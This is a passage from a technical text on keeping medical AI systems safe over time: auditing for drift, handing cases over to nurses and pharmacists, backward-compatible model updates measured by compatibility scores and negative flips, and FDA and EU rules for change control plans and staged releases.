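The first term comes from sampling. A 5% audit picks up one error in 20 on average, so this term is 20 whatever the error rate. The second term comes from the delay and adds about 17, for a total of about 37. Cutting the delay to one day would reduce the total to about 21, and doubling the audit instead would reduce it to about 27.

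A single error found by the audit doesn't prove that anything has changed, since the audit would find one about every 167 days even at the old rate. Finding two in 34 days is much stronger evidence, because at the old rate that would happen only about 2% of the time. But waiting for the audit to find a second error allows about 20 more to occur.

The hospital can get earlier warnings from figures it can track without knowing the correct answers, such as patients' ages, the average dose, the share of deferred cases and how often nurses reject a recommendation. These figures are only indirect signs of error. A ward may receive older patients without any loss of accuracy, and if a new guideline changes the correct dose of a drug, the error rate jumps while the inputs and outputs look the same as before. Watching many figures also produces false alarms. If the hospital watches 50 figures, each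 with a 1% chance of a false alarm per week, it should expect one false alarm every two weeks.

The audit has to include a random sample of accepted outputs. Auditing only the deferred cases would save money, because people already work out the answers to those. In the example with 1,000 cases, however, it would find the 70 errors among the deferred cases and miss the 30 among the accepted outputs. If drift doubled those 30, the figures from the deferred cases might not change.

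When the evidence of drift is strong enough, the hospital can defer more cases or exclude the affected patients until it finds the cause. Retraining takes longer, because the tests have to start again.

### Handing over to a person

The ASTM standard allows a person to act as the recovery function, but it requires that function to be available when the monitor selects it, and people often are not. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, told him three times to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that rate of descent, the aircraft would have lost about 900 more feet with each second of delay.

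A designer who wants a person to take over should add up the time the handover takes and set the trigger at least that early. Suppose a nurse needs one minute to notice a pump's alarm, two to reach the bed, two to read the chart and one to change the flow. If the patient's blood pressure is falling by 3 units a minute over those six minutes, the alarm must sound while the pressure is still at least 18 units above the lowest safe value. If that would cause too many false alarms, the pump should first switch to a safe flow and then alert the nurse.

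Many handovers can also come at once. If a laboratory changes the format of its kidney test and the input check rejects 30% of the day's 1,200 doses, pharmacists have 360 extra cases, which take 60 hours at ten minutes each. The hospital needs to decide beforehand which patients can receive a standard dose and whose cases pharmacists should review first. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* cites warnings that having a person in the loop can give a false sense of security, which would happen here if the hospital planned as though it had unlimited pharmacists.

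Better AI also leaves people with less practice, and complacency makes this worse. If the program defers 1% of its doses, 20 pharmacists share 12 cases a day, or about four a week each. At 0.1%, each pharmacist gets one case about every two and a half weeks, and it will probably be difficult.

The random audit can supply some of the missing practice, as long as pharmacists work out each dose before they see the AI's recommendation. At 60 audited doses a day, each of the 20 pharmacists would work out three. These are mostly routine cases, so the hospital should add some difficult ones from its records and occasionally rehearse a complete failure of the AI.

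## Updating a system without surprising its users

A hospital that finds drift, or whose supplier offers a better model, has to decide whether to replace software its staff already know. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) showed that a more accurate version can still lead them to worse decisions. The workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor who decides which patients should join a costly support program after they leave hospital. An AI predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will be readmitted, and over a year the doctor learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but errs on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and may now make wrong decisions for some of them.

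### Counting new errors

Bansal and colleagues measure this problem with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

$$C(h_1, h_2) = \frac{\text{cases that both versions get right}}{\text{cases that the old version gets right}}$$

Here $h_1$ is the old version and $h_2$ the new one. Among 1,000 patients, the doctor's old system is right about 950 and the new one about 980. The score depends on how many of the new system's 20 errors are on patients the old system got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses a related measure, the negative flip rate, which is the share of all cases that change from right to wrong. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) describes Srivastava and colleagues' measure, which is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made.

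| | All 20 errors are new | All 20 are old errors |
|---|---|---|
| Patients that both versions get right | 930 | 950 |
| Compatibility score | 97.9% | 100% |
| Negative flip rate | 2% | 0% |
| Share of the new version's errors that are old | 0% | 100% |

A compatibility score of 97.9% is the lowest that an update to 98% accuracy could get here. If the old and new systems' errors were unrelated, the score would be 98%. For accurate systems, the last row of the table is therefore much more informative than the compatibility score.

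None of these figures shows which patients the new errors affect. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 patients are elderly and the old system was right about all of them. If all 20 new errors affect elderly patients, the error rate for that group rises from zero to 10%, while the overall rate falls from 5% to 2%.

Bansal and colleagues also distinguish two standards for an update. A globally compatible update gets everything right that the old version got right, while a locally compatible one has to do this only where a particular user trusts the system. The local standard is easier to meet because it allows new errors where the user already checks every answer, and they do little harm there. But a hospital with 200 nurses can't track when each of them trusts the system, so it usually has to aim for the global standard.

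### The assembly-line game with an update

To test whether compatibility matters to people, the researchers used the assembly-line game in which workers learn when to trust an AI called Marvin. Each game had 150 rounds, and after 75 the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the error boundary stayed the same. For a second group, it changed compatibly. For example, if Marvin had failed on blue squares before, it might now fail only on small blue squares. For a third group, Marvin began making errors on objects it used to get right.

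Compatible updates raised workers' scores. Workers who got the incompatible update scored lower than those whose AI system, Marvin, never improved, because they had to learn a new set of cases in which it made errors.

The damage can be so large because the game pays 4 cents for accepting a right answer and deducts 16 for accepting a wrong one. A worker who knows the old boundary earns 320 cents per 100 objects. Suppose the new Marvin makes 15 errors, all on objects the old version got right. A worker who keeps her old habits now accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which earns 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If the old version had also got those 15 objects wrong, she would still earn 320 cents.

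An incompatible update can still increase the worker's total earnings over a long enough period. Once she knows the new boundary, she earns 340 cents per 100 objects, or 0.2 cents more per object than before. If relearning takes 45 rounds at the reduced rate, it costs her 135 cents, which she recovers after another 675 objects. In a hospital, though, mistakes made during relearning can harm patients, and better results for later patients don't undo that harm.

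### A training penalty for new errors

Developers usually train a model to minimise a loss $L$ that depends only on the correct answers. The old version plays no part in that loss, so training gives no preference to keeping its successes. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty that they call dissonance:

$$L_c = L + \lambda_c \cdot D, \qquad D(x, y, h_1, h_2) = \mathbf{1}(h_1(x) = y) \cdot L(x, y, h_2)$$

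Here $y$ is the correct answer for case $x$, and $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the old version was right and 0 otherwise, so each case the old version got right counts $1 + \lambda_c$ times. With $\lambda_c = 1$, an error on such a case counts twice as much as the same error on a case the old version got wrong.

The researchers first checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. For each of three tasks, they trained an old version on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000. The tasks were predicting whether a convict will commit another crime, whether a patient will die in hospital and whether a borrower will fail to repay. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the share of pairs of one positive and one negative case in which the model ranks the positive case higher. A random ranking scores 0.5.

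| Task | Type of model | Old version | New version | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72% |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66% |
| Hospital deaths | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40% |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53% |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63% |
| Hospital deaths | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76% |

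Every new version ranked cases better but lost between a quarter and three fifths of the old version's right answers. A model that keeps only 40% of the old right answers, the lowest score here, can be more accurate overall only if the old one was right in fewer than about 62.5% of cases. A model can rank patients better and still give more wrong answers, for example because its cut-off between high and low risk has moved. Part of the incompatibility may therefore come from the cut-off, which developers can adjust without retraining. Training on 25 times as much data is also a larger change than most updates.

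Adding a penalty for new errors raised compatibility at first with little loss of performance, but pushing compatibility close to 100% reduced performance much more. The researchers also tried training the new version to imitate the old one's stated probabilities, but this teaches it the old mistakes too. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021) reports that the penalty gave the best trade-off between compatibility and performance. These tests used stored data, so they don't show how much the penalty would help people at work.

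*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adjusts the penalty to each user. In one set of results, choosing a suitable variant for each of six users improved the trade-off by 3.9% to 60.5%, though some variants made it worse for some users. The method suits software with one user per case, but on a ward it could recommend different doses to two nurses caring for the same patient.

### Later ways to reduce changed predictions

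New errors can appear even when developers change almost nothing. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* describes work that found many negative flips (inputs the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) between two models that differed only in the random numbers that training started from. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found the same problem in models that classify text, even after the slightest changes to training.

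Later methods for reducing these flips fall into three groups, the first of which changes how the new model is trained. Positive-congruent training gives more weight to cases the old model got right, much as the dissonance penalty does. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* starts from the strict condition that the new model make no new errors, then relaxes it so that developers can train for it. In practice, the paper uses distillation, which trains the new model partly to match the old one's outputs.

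Other methods combine models. Averaging the outputs of several models reduces negative flips even when the old model isn't one of them, probably because it evens out random differences between training runs. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) deals with a model retrained on a larger dataset. It mixes the weights of the old and new models to cut new errors while keeping the accuracy gained from the extra data.

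The remaining methods keep the old model's predictions and decide case by case whether to replace them. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) uses a restricted form of this approach to teach a model when to decline to answer. The answering model stays fixed, and the update can only replace an answer with a refusal, so it can't add a wrong answer but may withhold a right one. The developers set the threshold for refusing by measuring how many right answers it would withhold on images kept out of training. A hospital could update its deferral rule in the same way, as long as its pharmacists have time for the extra cases.

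### Language models that change between versions

According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, researchers now also use negative flips to measure changes between versions of a language model. They also apply the measure to preference alignment, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer.

Counting flips is harder for language models because two runs of the same version can already differ. The erratic agent described earlier solves any task 70% of the time. If a supplier runs it twice, it will succeed the first time and fail the second in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of tasks, although nothing has changed. In general, the negative flip rate between two independent runs of one version is

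$$\frac{1 - C_{\text{out}}}{4}$$

where $C_{\text{out}}$ is the agent's outcome consistency. For GPT-5.5, whose corrected consistency was about 0.64, this comes to 9% of tasks. A supplier who compares versions should therefore run the old one twice to find this baseline. Only flips above the baseline are evidence that the update did harm.

The Princeton study found that a more accurate version is not always more reliable. It can also make the checks around it work less well. In *Beyond Compilation*, for example, the judge raised more false alarms about newer models. A hospital that changes the model behind its letter writer should therefore also re-test the grader, the input checks and the deferral rule.

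The model is only one part of a system that can change. In August 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists the changes the paper considers, which include new prompts, document retrieval methods and guardrails. Many of these devices run on another company's model. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that device makers may need to monitor that model as well as their own software. The FDA paper sets no requirements, but a hospital can already ask its supplier who will notice when the underlying model changes.

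The hospital removes one source of surprise by asking for a named version of the model that the supplier promises not to change, rather than the latest one. It still has to control the prompts, documents and filters itself, and a change of server can alter the output even if the model stays the same.

A fixed version also lasts only until the supplier retires it. Suppose the hospital needs six weeks to test a replacement, two to inform staff and eight to introduce it ward by ward. If the supplier gives 12 weeks' notice, it will retire the old version four weeks before the replacement reaches every ward. Before buying the system, the hospital should agree with the supplier on the retirement date, or at least on a notice period longer than the hospital needs to release a replacement.

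The hospital can run a regression test after each change, using a stored set of cases with known requirements. The test for the letter writer should compare allergies, drugs and doses instead of wording, since a new version will phrase nearly every letter differently. The set should include cases from past incidents, and the developers should keep part of it sealed so that they can't tune the prompts to it. A small reference set, as in *100 instances is all you need*, can give a first estimate, but it can't show that the model meets a limit of one error in 1,000.

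### Freezing the system

Leaving the system unchanged is the simplest policy. Staff keep a useful mental model of it, and the tests and proofs still apply to the program in use. But *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* points out that a static model gradually loses accuracy as patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment change. An unchanged system can therefore surprise its users too, because its error boundary no longer fits the cases they see.

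A simple calculation shows how often updating makes sense. Let $K$ be the extra harmful errors that each update causes while users relearn the system, $g$ the monthly increase in the rate of harmful errors per month without an update, and $T$ the months between updates. If each update returns the error rate to its starting level, the average number of extra harmful errors per month is

$$\frac{K}{T} + \frac{gT}{2}, \qquad \text{which is lowest when } T = \sqrt{\frac{2K}{g}}$$

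Suppose each update of the dose program causes 1.8 extra harmful doses ($K$), and drift raises the monthly number of harmful doses by 0.1 each month ($g$) until the next update. The best interval between updates is then six months, which averages 0.6 extra harmful doses a month. Updating monthly would average 1.85, and updating every two years about 1.3. If better compatibility cut the harm from each update to a quarter, the best interval would fall to three months. A hospital will rarely know $K$ or $g$ precisely, but the formula shows why it should seldom update a program that drifts slowly and whose updates are disruptive.

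Regulation can also push makers towards freezing their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* reports that in the European Union an update to a medical device may require a new conformity assessment, the check a product must pass before sale. The cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell devices with a static model.

### Updating in approved steps

In the United States, a maker that significantly changes a device's design, components or intended use must normally send FDA a new premarket notification. For planned changes, the maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Once FDA approves the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each one. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act is the legal basis for these plans and, according to FDA slides, applies to all types of devices.

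The current guidance for AI is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a final version from August 2025. It recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned modifications. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* recommends that this be specific and state whether each change will happen automatically or by hand, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ from site to site.
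2. A protocol for developing, validating and introducing each modification. This covers how the maker handles data, retrains the model, evaluates it against criteria fixed in advance and updates the devices in use.
3. An assessment of how the modifications affect safety and effectiveness.

The guidance covers the main routes to the US market, but its recommendations are not binding. It also explains when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for the dose program might allow yearly retraining on new records from adult wards, but it would not cover extending the program to children unless the maker had included that change.

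The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, have used such a plan to update it. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes the update. The new version had to meet the original targets for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that it clears). No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The makers also had to show for subgroups that the new version was not inferior to the previous one, which usually means not worse by more than a margin set beforehand.

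Those conditions are sensible, but they don't by themselves limit new errors. Suppose a subgroup has 200 patients and each version is correct for 180 of them. The new version meets the conditions, yet its 20 errors could all be on patients the old version got right. To find out, the makers have to run both versions on the same patients and count how many results changed from right to wrong.

Comparing each version only with the one before it allows performance to slip a little at a time. If a plan accepts a loss of up to 2 percentage points per update, five updates could take a subgroup from 90% to 80% without failing a check. If the subgroup is small, the system might still meet its overall targets. The plan should therefore also compare each subgroup's results with those from the version that the regulator first approved.

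Manufacturers continue to use these plans. In June 2026, GE HealthCare (2026) announced that the FDA had cleared a program that outlines structures on scans for radiotherapy. The clearance includes a plan for future updates to the program's models.

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, a substantial modification requires a new assessment unless the supplier defined and documented the change in advance, during the first assessment. The Act does not state how detailed that definition must be. A proposed reform of the EU's medical device rules would introduce change control plans, but these would only help with changes the maker can foresee. Updating a system for an unexpected drug or scanner would still require a full review.

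### Learning continuously within bounds

A system that learns after every case can respond to such a change within days. But the hospital then has no fixed version to test, and nurses have no set time to relearn how the system behaves.

Frequent updates are also hard to test when the limit is strict. Suppose the dose program produces a new version every week. Every test adds another chance of a false pass, so to keep the yearly risk of one at 5%, the hospital would have to divide that 5% among 52 tests. For a limit of one failure in 10,000, each test would then need about 69,500 new cases without failure, but the hospital makes only 8,400 recommendations a week.

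One way to let a system keep learning is to restrict its adjustments so that they can't break the error limit. Suppose a hospital's limit is 10% of the correct dose, and tests have shown that a fixed version stays within 8% as often as the hospital requires. A learning part may then adjust each dose by up to 1.8%, because the result is at most 1.08 × 1.018 = 1.099 times the correct dose, which is inside the limit. (A 2% adjustment would be too much, because 1.08 × 1.02 is 1.102.) The guarantee doesn't depend on what the program learns. But the fixed version has to meet a tighter limit, and learning can correct only small errors.

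A hospital can also limit the system's learning to a setting whose effects its staff understand. The adaptive conformal method described earlier, for example, changes the width of the intervals but not the estimates. For a drug pump, runtime assurance can enforce a maximum flow no matter how the learning controller changes.

For larger changes, the learning copy can run in the background while nurses use a fixed version. The copy replaces the fixed version only after it passes the planned tests, so training is automated but updates still happen in approved steps. The training data also need care, because if the program learns from the doses that nurses finally give, every wrong recommendation a nurse accepts becomes an example of a correct dose.

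Updating the dose program in approved steps is the most reasonable policy, because its errors are dangerous and its patient population changes slowly. A small pump controller that has been proved to meet its requirement may be better left unchanged until that requirement changes. Continuous learning suits settings such as the width of an interval, where a fixed limit restricts the harm and the correct answers are known quickly.

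### A release procedure

Suppose the hospital has a new version of the dose program. It can release it in five steps:

1. Test again whether the program meets its tolerance limit.
2. List the new errors and changed outputs for each subgroup.
3. Tell users where the behaviour has changed and what to do about it.
4. Release the version in stages.
5. Keep the old version ready, with written conditions for going back.

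In step 1, the hospital can save pharmacists time by running both versions on the same cases. Where they give exactly the same dose, the update can't have added an error, so the new version's error rate is at most the old version's rate plus the negative flip rate. Suppose the original test showed, with 97.5% confidence, that the old version exceeds its limit in no more than one dose in 20,000. If the hospital shows the same for negative flips, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the new version exceeds the limit in no more than one dose in 10,000. This takes about 73,800 cases without a negative flip, which stored records from several hospitals could supply. If the versions differ on 1% of them, pharmacists review only about 740 doses, compared with 29,956 in a full test. The shortcut fails if patients have changed since the original test, which is often why the hospital wants an update,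 and the hospital then needs the full test.

A list of new errors will be very short for a program this accurate, so step 2 should also cover changed outputs that are still within the limit. If recommended doses for patients over 80 have fallen by 6%, nurses will notice and may wrongly override the new doses.

The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) recommends that a change control plan specify how the maker will tell users about changes. A nurse can act on "For patients on dialysis, this version is less reliable than the last one, so call the pharmacist," but not on "Improved accuracy." The study by Cabrera and colleagues suggested that people need the instruction as well as the warning. If an update makes the system much less reliable for a subgroup of patients, the hospital should automatically send that subgroup's cases to a pharmacist, or reject the update.

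The release can begin with shadow deployment, in which the new version runs on real patients' data but nobody sees its output. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists this among the ways FDA is considering to confirm that a device works. Shadow deployment reveals problems with live data, such as a laboratory result in an unexpected format, but not how nurses react. To learn that, the hospital needs one ward to use the new version first. If that ward produces 1,400 doses in two weeks and none is out of limit, the error rate could still be as high as one in 470. The ward trial can show whether nurses understand the change, but it is too small to replace the test in step 1.

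Returning to the old version is also an update, and it can surprise people again. In the 1,000-patient example, suppose all 20 of the new version's errors were new. Going back removes those 20 errors but restores the 50 that the new version had corrected, so the compatibility score for going back is 930/980, or 94.9%. A doctor who has just learned to trust the system on those 50 patients would now be wrong to trust it. The hospital should therefore decide early in each stage whether to go back, before staff have adapted to the new version, and should announce the return as clearly as it announced the update.
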